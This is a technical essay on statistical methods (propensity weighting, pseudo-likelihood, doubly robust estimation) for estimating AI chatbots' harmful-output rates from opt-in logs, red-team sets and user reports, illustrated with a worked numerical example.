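# Estimating harmful-output rates from self-selected user interactions: propensity weighting and the honesty of Rubin-style intervals

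## What is estimated, and from which samples

The harmful-output rate of an AI system is the share of its interactions in which the output counts as harmful. Developers, regulators and outside researchers use such rates to compare models, check whether a safeguard works and judge how many people a fault is likely to reach. A company that runs a chatbot can grade a random sample of its own traffic. Almost everyone else has to use interactions collected in other ways, such as conversations that users agreed to share, prompts that testers wrote to make a model misbehave, or complaints that users posted after a bad answer. The harmful share in such a collection can be far from the share in all traffic.

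Survey statisticians faced the same difficulty with volunteers and opt-in internet panels. Their usual remedy is to estimate how likely each kind of person was to enter the sample and give more weight to the kinds that seldom do. Formulas that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data can be used alongside weighting to pool several estimates and put an interval around the result. The interval is useful only if it contains the true rate about as often as its stated level, usually 95%. Whether it does depends first on what the rate measures and how the interactions entered the sample.

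### A mean over a finite population

Take a stated population of N interactions, for example every conversation that a service handled in one week. Write yᵢ = 1 if the output of interaction i counts as harmful under a stated definition, and yᵢ = 0 if it does not. The harmful-output rate is the mean

p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

Nothing in this formula is random, so grading all N interactions without error would give p exactly. The estimate is uncertain only because nobody grades them all. But the formula does not specify the unit, the period or the definition of harm, and each of these choices can change p substantially.

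The rate may be estimated per turn (one prompt and its response), per conversation or per user. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. These rates describe what users wrote, but the choice of unit affects rates of harmful outputs in the same way, because a user who sends many messages is counted as flagged if any one of them is. For suicide, the estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differed. The user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs.

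How much the harmful share differs between turns, conversations and users depends on how heavily people use the system. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) compares two collections with very different levels of use per person. WildChat-4.8M, a public log of chatbot conversations, has 7.85 million turns in 4.74 million conversations from 2.64 million users, nearly 95% of whom have a single conversation. A thousand harmful turns, each from a different user, would affect 0.013% of its turns, 0.021% of its conversations and 0.038% of its users. The other collection has about 825,000 turns from only 300 people, or some 2,750 each. If everyone had that many turns and one turn in a thousand were harmful at random, about 94% of the users would have at least one harmful turn.

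The period matters because the mix of users changes even when the model stays the same. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The shift came from newcomers who used the system differently, while individual users hardly changed their habits. Harms associated with particular tasks would therefore have become more or less common without any change in the software. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, tracked the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour across successive GPT-5 models. Rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from that deployment to the next, although changes to the models'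 standing instructions during the same months make the comparison harder to interpret.

One week of data from one service can give rates a hundred times apart, depending on which harms and which conversations are counted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and visible signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. When moderate cases and all three forms of distortion are included, the rate is about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. The study also screened out conversations in which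 the user showed malicious intent, which are central to many other definitions of harm.

Even a production rate, which a developer measures in a deployed model's real traffic, describes a limited population. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, API users, Codex and conversations with attached files. Their graders labelled only the last response in each conversation. The researchers describe the results as most representative of this filtered traffic, and people may take some of their more delicate questions to temporary chats. The production rate is still the best available benchmark for the traffic it covers.

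### Random samples and the intervals they justify

The inclusion probability of an interaction, πᵢ, is its chance of entering the sample. In a probability sample, the researcher sets πᵢ in advance and makes it greater than zero for every interaction in the population. The simplest design draws n of the N interactions and gives each the same chance, n/N. In a non-probability sample, interactions enter by an unknown process, so πᵢ is unknown.

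The harmful share in the sample, p̂, would vary a little if the study were repeated. Its bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true rate p, and its standard error is the typical size of its scatter around that average. For a simple random sample that takes in only a small part of the population, the standard error is about √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p̂. For example, Sharma and colleagues found a rate of 0.048% in 1.5 million conversations, or about 720 cases. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.0018 percentage points and an interval close to the 0.045% to 0.052% they report.

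Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate p. It is a property of the procedure, since any single interval either contains p or misses it. An interval is honest if its coverage is at least its stated level, so an honest 95% interval contains p in at least 95% of repeated studies.

A probability sample gives honest intervals with few assumptions. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, published in Statistics Canada's journal, calls probability sampling "the only method that is guaranteed to produce accurate confidence intervals" without assumptions about the people outside the sample. The guarantee holds because the standard error measures the scatter created by the researcher's own random draw. It also requires everyone drawn to respond, which is less of a worry with stored conversations than with people. With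 a non-probability sample, the standard error can still be calculated, but it measures only scatter and not bias.

The same comment gives an example from outside AI. The best available survey put the share of Americans who do volunteer work at 24.8%. Statisticians then estimated the share from a non-probability sample, once by weighting and once by predicting the answers, using demographics, home ownership and medical insurance as the recorded features. Both estimates were close to 50%, with standard errors below one percentage point. The true figure was more than twenty standard errors away. People who volunteer were much more likely to be in the sample, and none of the recorded features captured that.

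Any correction requires a reference sample, which is a random sample of the same population that records the covariates (features such as topic, language or length) but may lack the harm label. Hicke and Tomlinson in effect built one for Copilot when they drew about 1,000 conversations a day, 175,061 in all, and classified each by the user's intent and subject without grading any for harm. Their sample covers only users who had not appeared in the first three months of 2024. A developer could publish the counts from such a sample without releasing any conversations.

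### Logs that users agree to before they chat

For the interactions that outsiders can actually get, the most useful thing to ask is when the selection happened relative to the output.

In an opt-in log, people consent before they chat. The best-known example is WildChat. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, set up two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations. Anyone could use them for free and without an account if they agreed to let the institute collect their chats. The original release contains one million conversations from about a year starting in April 2023. The expanded release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

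Users consent before they chat, so the harmfulness of a response cannot affect whether the opening exchange enters the log. It may affect whether later turns do, since a user who dislikes an answer may leave. The selection acts on users and on what they choose to type. Ai2 warns that the site mostly attracts developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations that people would avoid where they have to register, which would raise the harmful share. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raised the opposite possibility, that chats people share voluntarily contain too few sensitive uses. Karnam and colleagues add an observer effect, in which people who know that a researcher may read their messages may write different ones. All three effects are plausible, and we cannot tell from the log alone which is largest.

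WildChat is heavily skewed compared with ordinary traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones in their tasks and subjects. By the end of the period they studied, text generation made up 55.3% of WildChat tasks and 11.6% of Copilot tasks. From September 2024 the log also contains large bursts of prompts built from one template, evidently sent by programs, and Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after that date from their main analysis. An estimate of "the rate in WildChat" therefore depends on the cutoff date the analyst chooses. Conversations are also short. In a random subset of about 100,000 drawn by Sheahan and Carroll, roughly 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

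WildChat's conversations took place on a separate site, so a conversation on ChatGPT itself had no chance of entering the dataset. An analyst who weights WildChat to represent ChatGPT's traffic therefore has to assume that its conversations can stand in for similar ones on ChatGPT. The sampling doesn't justify this assumption, but there is some evidence for it. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the final responses with newer models and got within roughly a factor of three of production rates on average.

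### Prompts that testers choose in order to provoke harm

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. Some red-teamers write the attacks themselves, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains conversations by crowdworkers paid and instructed to test helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, including HH-RLHF, and trained a classifier to predict the source from the user's messages alone. The classifier was most accurate on HH-RLHF, correctly identifying 86% of its conversations. Much of that accuracy may come from the crowdwork setting rather than the attacks, but either way these conversations do not resemble what people type into a chatbot on their own account.

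Other testers take their prompts from real traffic. Williams and colleagues explain that the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's safety reports are production prompts that had already induced misbehaviour in a model. In its work on mental health, OpenAI tested models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. The earlier version of GPT-5 fell short on 73% of them and the updated version on 8%. OpenAI says such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Failures fell by almost 90% on the test, but OpenAI estimated that they fell by only 65% in difficult mental-health conversations from recent production traffic.

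A failure rate on prompts like these depends on the prompts as much as on the model. An attack that a tester invents was not drawn from a population of real interactions, so it has no inclusion probability to estimate. Focusing on dangerous cases is a problem only when the inclusion probabilities are unknown. An evaluator who oversamples risky conversations from traffic at chosen rates still has a probability sample and can correct for the oversampling exactly. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for failures too rare to show up in a uniform sample.

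### Reports that users make after seeing the output

A user report enters a collection because of what the system said. On the Chinese social network Weibo, the chatbot Comment Robert replies to people's posts, and users who disliked its replies could send them to an account named "Robert Victims Alliance". *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) draws on more than 4,100 of these submissions from February to December 2024. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered 28,058 Reddit posts and 348,231 comments about seven chatbots, covering November 2022 to June 2025, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering.

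Collections of this sort are good for learning what goes wrong, but they lack the denominator needed for a rate, since the 4,100 submissions come with no count of the replies that nobody sent in. A more serious problem is that weights based on recorded features cannot correct for selection that depends on harm itself. Two interactions can match on topic, length, language and every other recorded feature and still have very different chances of appearing in the collection because only one output was harmful.

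User reports may understate harm. Besides their random sample, Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs up more often than average, so a complaints channel would miss harms that users enjoyed. The flagged share of these rated conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed or only the kind of person who leaves feedback.

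Some collections that look like opt-in logs belong here. The conversations in *ShareChat* (2025) come from links that users chose to make public, and they could make that choice after seeing the finished conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 145 transcripts, filtered from 553 that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated, and notes that the donors decided what to share. Karnam and colleagues partly avoided this problem. Their 300 participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and then donated them, 138,000 conversations in all. Donors who hand over a whole history have much less control over which conversations are included, and most of the messages were written before anyone had mentioned a study. The sample is still selected by person, since it consists of paid volunteers with at least 100 conversations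 and 90 days of activity.

### Different models attract different users

Selection also interferes with comparisons between models, even within a single log. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analyzes 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 models, most of them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare chatbots. The researchers used labels that an automatic moderation system gave each message to measure how often users wrote messages classed as harassment or hate. They separated the user's first message, which cannot be a reaction to anything the model did in that conversation, from the messages that followed a response.

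Across the 24 models with enough data, the share of first messages that were flagged ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, a ratio of 35.8. The lowest share is based on six flagged messages, and many users had pasted the same opening prompts. The ratio fell to 15.4 after the researchers removed the duplicates. Among messages that followed a response, the share ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%, a ratio of 6.7. Most of the difference between models therefore existed before the models had answered, and Zeng, Hasan and He attribute it to which users each model attracts.

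The data cannot show how much of this comes from different people and how much from the same people sending different prompts to different models. The percentages also don't carry over to everyday assistants, because people visit such a site partly to provoke. Messages counted as hostile are not always aimed at the assistant. In a check of flagged messages that the researchers' own list of hostile phrases had missed, only 8.1% were, and most of the rest asked it to produce toxic text. If anything, this makes the finding more relevant to harmful-output rates, because such requests are likely to lead to harmful output. A model with a high harmful-output rate in such a log may be worse than the others, or it may be equally good but receive more harmful requests.

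Suh and Chang tested how far matching similar conversations removes such differences. They matched pairs of datasets on users' goals, subject, length and how later turns followed from earlier ones. Their classifier could still tell the two sources apart 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching had lowered its accuracy by only three to six percentage points. The remaining differences may be unrelated to harm, which the study did not examine, but the result shows that matching on a handful of recorded features can miss much of what distinguishes two datasets.

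### A running example

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Everyday conversations make up 90% of these, and 0.1% of their outputs are harmful. The other 10% are sensitive conversations, for instance about health or personal crises, and 2% of their outputs are harmful. Users can agree to share a conversation before it starts. They share 2% of the everyday conversations but only 0.5% of the sensitive ones, because they are more guarded about them.

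| Kind | All conversations | Harmful | Shared | Shared and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900,000 | 900 (0.1%) | 18,000 | 18 (0.1%) |
| Sensitive | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,900 (0.29%) | 18,500 | 28 (0.15%) |

The true rate is 0.29%, but the raw rate in the log is 0.15%, about half. On average, the raw rate is very nearly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of the average inclusion probability among harmful interactions to the average among all interactions. Here 28 of 2,900 harmful conversations enter the log, or 0.97%, compared with 1.85% of all conversations. The ratio is 0.52, and 0.52 times 0.29% is 0.15%. If harmful conversations were as likely to enter the log as the rest, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no bias, however few people shared their conversations.

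Treating the 18,500 conversations as a random sample gives a standard error of 0.029 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.10% to 0.21%, well below the true rate of 0.29%. A true random sample of that size would typically give an interval from about 0.21% to 0.37%. If the month were repeated many times with the same sharing habits, fewer than 1% of the intervals computed from shared conversations would contain the true rate, compared with the stated 95%. More data would lower this coverage further. If users shared ten times as often, at 20% and 5%, the raw rate would stay at 0.15% and the interval would narrow to between 0.13% and 0.17%.

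Within each kind of conversation, though, the log matches the full traffic, with harmful outputs in 0.1% of everyday conversations and 2% of sensitive ones. Statisticians call such selection ignorable, meaning that among conversations with the same recorded covariates (here, the kind of conversation), entry into the log does not depend on whether the output was harmful. The log's overall rate is wrong only because sensitive conversations make up 10% of the traffic but 2.7% of the log.

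## Estimating inclusion probabilities and weighting by them

If an analyst knew every conversation's chance of entering the log, correcting the running example would be easy. Users share 2% of everyday conversations, so each one in the log stands for 50 in the traffic. They share 0.5% of sensitive conversations, so each of those stands for 200. Weighting the logged conversations by these numbers restores the true mix. But nobody knows these probabilities, and the analyst can't estimate them from the log alone, because it contains only shared conversations. The analyst has to compare the log with a reference sample of the traffic. Chen, Li and Wu (2018) worked out how to do this in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, and much later work builds on their method.

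### The assumptions in terms of chat data

Suppose both samples record each conversation's topic, language, length, account age and model version. Selection is ignorable if two conversations that agree on all five have the same chance of entering the log, whether or not the output was harmful. For example, among short German conversations about medication, held by month-old accounts with the same model version, people who share must receive harmful answers as often as people who don't. Ignorability fails if people in distress share less and get harmful answers more often, since none of the five covariates records distress. Chen and colleagues repeat the political scientist Douglas Rivers's complaint that "ignorable" is an unfortunate word, because the analyst cannot ignore the selection.

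We cannot confirm this assumption from the data, as Yang, Kim and Song (2019) point out in *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data*. Checking it would require harm labels for the conversations that nobody shared. Yang, Kim and Song recommend controlling for every covariate that predicts both selection and the outcome, which in practice means starting from a long list of covariates.

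Account age, topic and conversation length all have problems as covariates. WildChat required no account, so account age is unavailable there even if a company records it for its own users. Topic labels usually come from an automatic classifier, and unless the analyst runs the same classifier on both samples, a difference in labelling will look like a difference in sharing. Conversation length is risky because a harmful answer can shorten or prolong a conversation. If people who share also tend to write longer conversations, comparing only conversations of equal length can create a link between sharing and harm where none existed. The length of the user's first message is safer because the user writes it before the model answers.

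Overlap requires every combination of covariates that occurs in the traffic to have some chance of entering the log. This fails most obviously for model version. The original WildChat release, for example, has no outputs from models after GPT-4, so there is nothing to weight for those models. Sheahan and Carroll filled this gap by regenerating responses. A consent form available only in English could also exclude other languages entirely.

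Chen and colleagues assume that, given the covariates, whether one conversation enters the log is independent of whether another does. This assumption fails whenever a user consents once and then contributes every later conversation. The weights may still be right on average, but a standard error that treats each conversation as a separate draw will usually be too small. Resampling whole users gives a better standard error.

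The method in *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (Leedy and Kim, 2026) also requires the two samples to be independent given the covariates. A conversation in the reference sample must be no more likely to be in the log than any other conversation with the same covariates. A company can guarantee this by drawing the reference sample at random from all its traffic. If it draws only from users who let it train on their data, as Williams and colleagues did for their production rates, independence is no longer guaranteed, because those users are probably also more willing to share conversations with researchers.

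### From the population likelihood to the pseudo-likelihood

Write U for the whole population of N conversations, L for the log and R for the reference sample. Let Iᵢ = 1 if conversation i is in the log and 0 if it is not. A propensity model expresses the inclusion probability πᵢ through the covariates xᵢ and some unknown coefficients θ. The usual choice is logistic regression:

πᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·xᵢ)).

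With the covariates of every conversation in U, the analyst could choose the θ that makes the observed pattern of sharing most probable. That means maximising the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ_U [Iᵢ log πᵢ + (1 − Iᵢ) log(1 − πᵢ)].

Rearranging the terms gives

ℓ(θ) = Σ_L log[πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] + Σ_U log(1 − πᵢ).

The sum over L needs only the log. The sum over U needs the covariates of all the traffic, which an outsider does not have, but a random sample is enough to estimate a total. If conversation i had probability ρᵢ of entering the reference sample, it stands for dᵢ = 1/ρᵢ conversations. Chen and colleagues therefore maximise the pseudo-likelihood

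ℓ*(θ) = Σ_L log[πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] + Σ_R dᵢ log(1 − πᵢ).

For a logistic model, the maximum is the θ that satisfies

Σ_L xᵢ = Σ_R dᵢ πᵢ xᵢ.

The left side adds up the covariates of the conversations people shared. The right side is the total the model predicts, estimated from the reference sample. If the covariates are indicators for kinds of conversation, the equation sets the predicted number of shared conversations of each kind equal to the actual number.

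In the running example, suppose the company draws 1% of its million conversations as a reference sample. The sample will contain about 9,000 everyday and 1,000 sensitive conversations, each standing for 100. The model must then satisfy 18,000 = 900,000 × π for everyday conversations and 500 = 100,000 × π for sensitive ones, which gives inclusion probabilities of 2% and 0.5%. This step doesn't use the harm labels.

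### Why classifying "log or reference sample" is not enough

If we pool the two samples and train a classifier to tell which one a conversation came from, the classifier estimates the chance that a conversation is in the log given that it is in one of the two samples, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes. That chance depends on the size of the reference sample, which has nothing to do with how readily people share, so it is not the inclusion probability.

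| Kind | In the log | In the reference sample | Classifier's probability | Odds | Odds × 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 18,000 | 9,000 | 66.7% | 2 | 2% |
| Sensitive | 500 | 1,000 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Inverting the classifier's probabilities gives weights of 1.5 and 3, so a sensitive conversation counts twice as much as an everyday one when it should count four times as much. The weighted rate is 0.20%, which is better than the raw 0.15% but still well below 0.29%. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, estimates based on this kind of pooling were invalid in every setting they tried.

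The odds in the table do contain the right information. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* uses Bayes' theorem to derive the correction, which multiplies the odds of "log" against "reference" by the conversation's probability of entering the reference sample:

πᵢ = ρᵢ × P(log | log or reference) / P(reference | log or reference).

Multiplying by ρᵢ matters most when the company samples some kinds of conversation more heavily than others. Suppose it wanted more of the difficult conversations, so it made its 10,000 reference conversations half everyday and half sensitive. An analyst who used the odds alone would weight the log to match a population that is half sensitive and estimate a rate of 1.05%.

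Another repair is to keep the classifier but weight each reference conversation by the number of conversations it represents. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, the article that those comments discuss, describes a 2011 version by Valliant and Dever, who shrink the reference weights slightly so that the pooled data add up to the population size. In the running example this gives 0.287%. The estimate is slightly off because the reference sample also represents the conversations in the log, and the error grows as the log covers more of the population.

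### The conditional likelihood

Leedy and Kim also compare the two samples, but they build the correct relation between the classifier's probability and πᵢ into the model. If the samples are independent, the chance that conversation i is in at least one of them is ρᵢ + πᵢ − ρᵢπᵢ. Given that it is in at least one, the chance that it is in the log is

qᵢ = πᵢ / (ρᵢ + πᵢ − ρᵢπᵢ).

They then choose θ to maximise the conditional log-likelihood over the combined sample, counting each conversation once:

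Σ_{L or R} [Iᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − Iᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)].

In the example, qᵢ is 0.02 / 0.0298, or 67.1%, for everyday conversations and 33.4% for sensitive ones. These are close to the naive classifier's probabilities, and differ slightly because roughly 185 conversations appear in both samples. But the analyst now uses πᵢ instead of qᵢ, which recovers the inclusion probabilities of 2% for everyday conversations and 0.5% for sensitive ones.

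When each kind of conversation has its own freely estimated probability, the pseudo-likelihood and the conditional likelihood give nearly the same answer. They can differ more when the model has many covariates and limited data. Leedy and Kim compared them on simulated populations of 10,000, with a reference sample of 500 and a self-selected sample of about 1,000. When the propensity model was correct and the outcome depended linearly on the covariates, the typical error of the weighted mean was 0.126 with their method and 0.154 with Chen and colleagues' method.

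Their method was more sensitive to a wrong model, though. When selection followed a quadratic curve and the analyst fitted a straight line, its bias was −0.063, against 0.014 for the older method. Its total error was still smaller, at 0.139 against 0.154, but bias is the greater concern for interval estimates. Both methods removed most of the unweighted mean's bias, which was −0.728.

The conditional likelihood also requires ρᵢ for the conversations in the log, including those the company never drew for its reference sample. Finding ρᵢ is trivial if the company samples 1% of everything, but an outsider may have to estimate it if the sampling scheme is complicated.

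### Weighting, predicting and doing both

Given estimated probabilities π̂ᵢ, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate of the harmful-output rate is

p̂_IPW = Σ_L (yᵢ / π̂ᵢ) / Σ_L (1 / π̂ᵢ).

The denominator estimates the population size. Dividing by the known N is also possible, but in the simulations of Chen and colleagues the version above had the smaller error whenever the propensity model was right. It has a practical advantage as well, because multiplying every π̂ᵢ by the same constant leaves it unchanged. An outsider who knows the mix of a company's traffic but not its volume can still use it. In the running example it gives

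(18 × 50 + 10 × 200) / (18,000 × 50 + 500 × 200) = 2,900 / 1,000,000 = 0.29%.

The outcome model takes the opposite route. The analyst uses the log to estimate m(x), the probability that an output is harmful given its covariates, predicts that probability for every conversation in the reference sample, and averages the predictions:

p̂_OM = Σ_R dᵢ m̂(xᵢ) / Σ_R dᵢ.

In the example, m̂ is 0.1% for everyday conversations and 2% for sensitive ones, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. Survey statisticians call this method mass imputation, because it treats every harm label in the reference sample as missing and fills it in. A cruder variant gives each conversation in the reference sample the label of the most similar conversation in the log.

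Weighting depends on a correct model of who shares, and prediction depends on a correct model of what is harmful. The doubly robust estimate needs only one of the two to be right:

p̂_DR = Σ_R dᵢ m̂(xᵢ) / Σ_R dᵢ + Σ_L [(yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) / π̂ᵢ] / Σ_L (1 / π̂ᵢ).

It starts from the average prediction and adds a correction, which is the weighted average of the outcome model's errors in the log. Suppose the outcome model is useless and predicts the raw rate of 0.15% for every conversation. With the correct weights, its average error is 0.29% − 0.15% = 0.14%, and adding this back gives 0.29%. If the outcome model is right but the analyst weights every conversation equally, the estimate is again 0.29%, because the errors average zero within each kind of conversation and the correction is therefore zero under any weights that depend only on kind. With both the useless outcome model and equal weights,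 the estimate is 0.15%, the same as the raw rate.

Chen and colleagues tested these estimates on simulated populations of 20,000 with four covariates. They made a model wrong by leaving out the fourth covariate. The weighted estimate failed when the propensity model lacked it, and the prediction estimate failed when the outcome model lacked it. The doubly robust estimate did well in both cases and when both models were right. They did not test leaving the covariate out of both models, which is what happens when nobody recorded it. Double robustness helps when one of the models is wrong, but both models rely on ignorable selection given the same covariates, which is why weighting and prediction failed together in the American volunteering example.

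The extra protection can also reduce precision somewhat. Leedy and Kim's own doubly robust estimate adjusts the weights until the weighted covariate totals in the self-selected sample match those estimated from the reference sample. When both models were correct and the reference sample had only 500 cases, its typical error was 0.133, slightly higher than the 0.126 for plain weighting.

With good covariates, these methods can give more accurate estimates than a small random sample that has the outcome recorded. Leedy and Kim treated 113,549 respondents to an American survey on culture as their population and estimated the share who had attended a classical music event. They repeatedly drew a self-selected sample of 4,000 and a random reference sample of 1,000. Weighting the self-selected sample gave a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 when they used the reference sample's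 true answers. Their propensity model used demographics and answers to dozens of other survey questions, and few chat logs contain nearly as much information about their users.

### What heavy weights cost

Weighting moves the running example's estimate to the right place but makes it less precise. With the traffic shares known, the variance of the weighted rate is approximately

0.9² × (0.001 × 0.999) / 18,000 + 0.1² × (0.02 × 0.98) / 500.

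The standard error is 0.066 percentage points, more than twice the raw log's 0.029. The 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.42% and contains the true rate of 0.29%. The raw log's interval, 0.10% to 0.21%, is narrower but does not contain the true rate. About 90% of the variance comes from the 500 sensitive conversations, although they make up less than 3% of the log. One more harmful output among them would raise the estimate by 0.02 percentage points, four times the effect of one more among the everyday conversations.

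Analysts often summarise the cost of weighting by an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula needs only the weights wᵢ:

n_eff = (Σ_L wᵢ)² / Σ_L wᵢ².

Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 15,400 here, which suggests that weighting has lost the equivalent of only a sixth of the 18,500 conversations. But the standard error of 0.066 points corresponds to a simple random sample of about 6,600. The formula assumes that the outcome varies equally at every weight, and in this log the harms are concentrated in the heavily weighted conversations. People are often reluctant to share the conversations in which a chatbot can do the most damage, so I expect the formula to be too optimistic for many opt-in logs. It is better to calculate the variance from the harm labels as well as the weights.

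The reference sample adds some uncertainty, but it can be much smaller than the log. With 10,000 reference conversations, the estimated share of sensitive traffic has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which barely widens the interval. With only 100, the added uncertainty would raise the variance of the final rate by about three quarters.

Weights can be much larger when a group rarely shares. Suppose 5,000 of the sensitive conversations are in a language whose speakers share one conversation in 5,000. On average, the log will contain one of these conversations, with a weight of 5,000. If its output is harmful, that one label adds half a percentage point to the estimated rate, which is more than the whole true rate. If the log contains none, the estimate leaves the group out.

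A common response is to cap the weights. In the running example, a cap of 100 would leave the everyday weight at 50 and halve the sensitive weight, and the estimate would fall to 0.20%. The interval becomes narrower because the cap restores part of the bias. *RAILS* (Chen, Guide and colleagues, 2025) built weights for a volunteer health database and found no easy way to choose a reasonable cutoff. Merging small groups is an alternative, but it assumes that the merged groups are similar in how they share interactions and how they suffer harm.

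### Better covariates or better algorithms

Logistic regression assumes a particular shape for the relation between covariates and sharing, while tree-based models can learn the shape from the data. Gradient boosting, for instance, adds up many small decision trees, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it. Such models are easy to use here because any classifier that produces sound probabilities can supply the odds for the odds formula. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* reports that Bayesian regression trees reduced bias and variance considerably in simulations where a linear model was wrong. Repeated draws from a Bayesian tree model also provide several sets of weights, and Rubin's rules can pool the resulting estimates.

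*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) tests when the flexibility of boosting reduces error. Liu, Wang and Li simulated a population in which 17% had the outcome, and drew a reference sample and a self-selected sample of 1,500 each. They compared logistic and boosted versions of a two-step method that models the difference between the samples, then corrects for unequal chances of selection into the reference sample. With the simplest selection rule, the typical error was 1.4 percentage points for the logistic version and 1.9 for the boosted one. With the most complicated rule, it was 2.9 for the logistic version and 1.4 for the boosted one.

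Those simulations gave every method all the covariates that drove selection, but researchers studying real volunteers usually lack some of them. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, found that the choice of variables made a big difference to accuracy and that complex statistical methods did not. Their study for Pew Research Center used more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels to test propensity weighting, matching and raking (adjusting weights until the totals for each characteristic agree with known figures), alone and in combination. They ran every method once with basic demographics and once with a longer list of variables, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys. According to Pew, earlier studies had found that weighting on demographics alone often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased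 it.

*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply on a statistics blog at Columbia University, accepts most of this but adds that complex methods are useful because they let the analyst adjust for more variables. *The Utility of a Random Forest Propensity Adjustment* (Jackson, Hasanbasri and colleagues, 2022) supports this point with a tracking poll of newspaper readers. The people entering the poll's opt-in panels changed between 2019 and 2020, so that readership began to predict who took part, and raking on the old list of variables no longer worked. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, brought the estimates much closer to those from the poll's random sample, largely because it used more variables, including readership. It also reduced Kish's effective sample size from 1,528 to 1,134.

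For chat logs, this suggests recording better covariates before trying a more elaborate model. A covariate for signs of personal crisis would probably help more than replacing logistic regression with boosting on topic and language. Analysts should also refit the propensity model for each period, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's mix of users shifted within months. Adding irrelevant variables can make the weights much more erratic, so Yang and colleagues select covariates statistically, keeping any that help to predict either selection or the outcome. If the outcome model is wrong, the doubly robust estimate needs even the covariates that predict only selection.

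### Why weights cannot repair red-team data

Red-team collections usually violate the overlap condition, which requires every conversation in the target population to have a positive probability of inclusion. Testers have no reason to ask a model for a pasta recipe or help with a spreadsheet, so everyday conversations like these have an inclusion probability of zero. Their weight, 1/0, is undefined, and the collection contains none of them to weight.

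Suppose testers produce 5,000 conversations for the service in the running example, all of them sensitive. Suppose also, generously, that these resemble users' own sensitive conversations so well that 2% of the outputs are harmful. Weighting by kind leaves the estimate at 2%, about seven times the true rate, because the sample contains only one kind. Sensitive conversations make up 10% of the traffic, so they contribute 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The sample contains no information about the other 90%, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.2% to 90.2%. Collecting more red-team conversations would not narrow that range.

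An outcome model can still make predictions for everyday conversations, but only by extending its formula to cases where nobody has tested it. The doubly robust estimate relies on these untested predictions too, because the log has no everyday conversations with which to measure and correct the model's errors.

Software may not warn of a lack of overlap, because logistic regression never returns a probability of exactly zero. If the only covariates are language and length, red-team prompts and ordinary messages may overlap well on both, and the weighted collection can match the traffic perfectly on them. But among English messages of 50 words, the ones testers wrote are much more likely to produce harm, so selection is not ignorable given only these covariates. Adding a covariate for the user's intent would make ignorability more plausible and would also reveal the lack of overlap.

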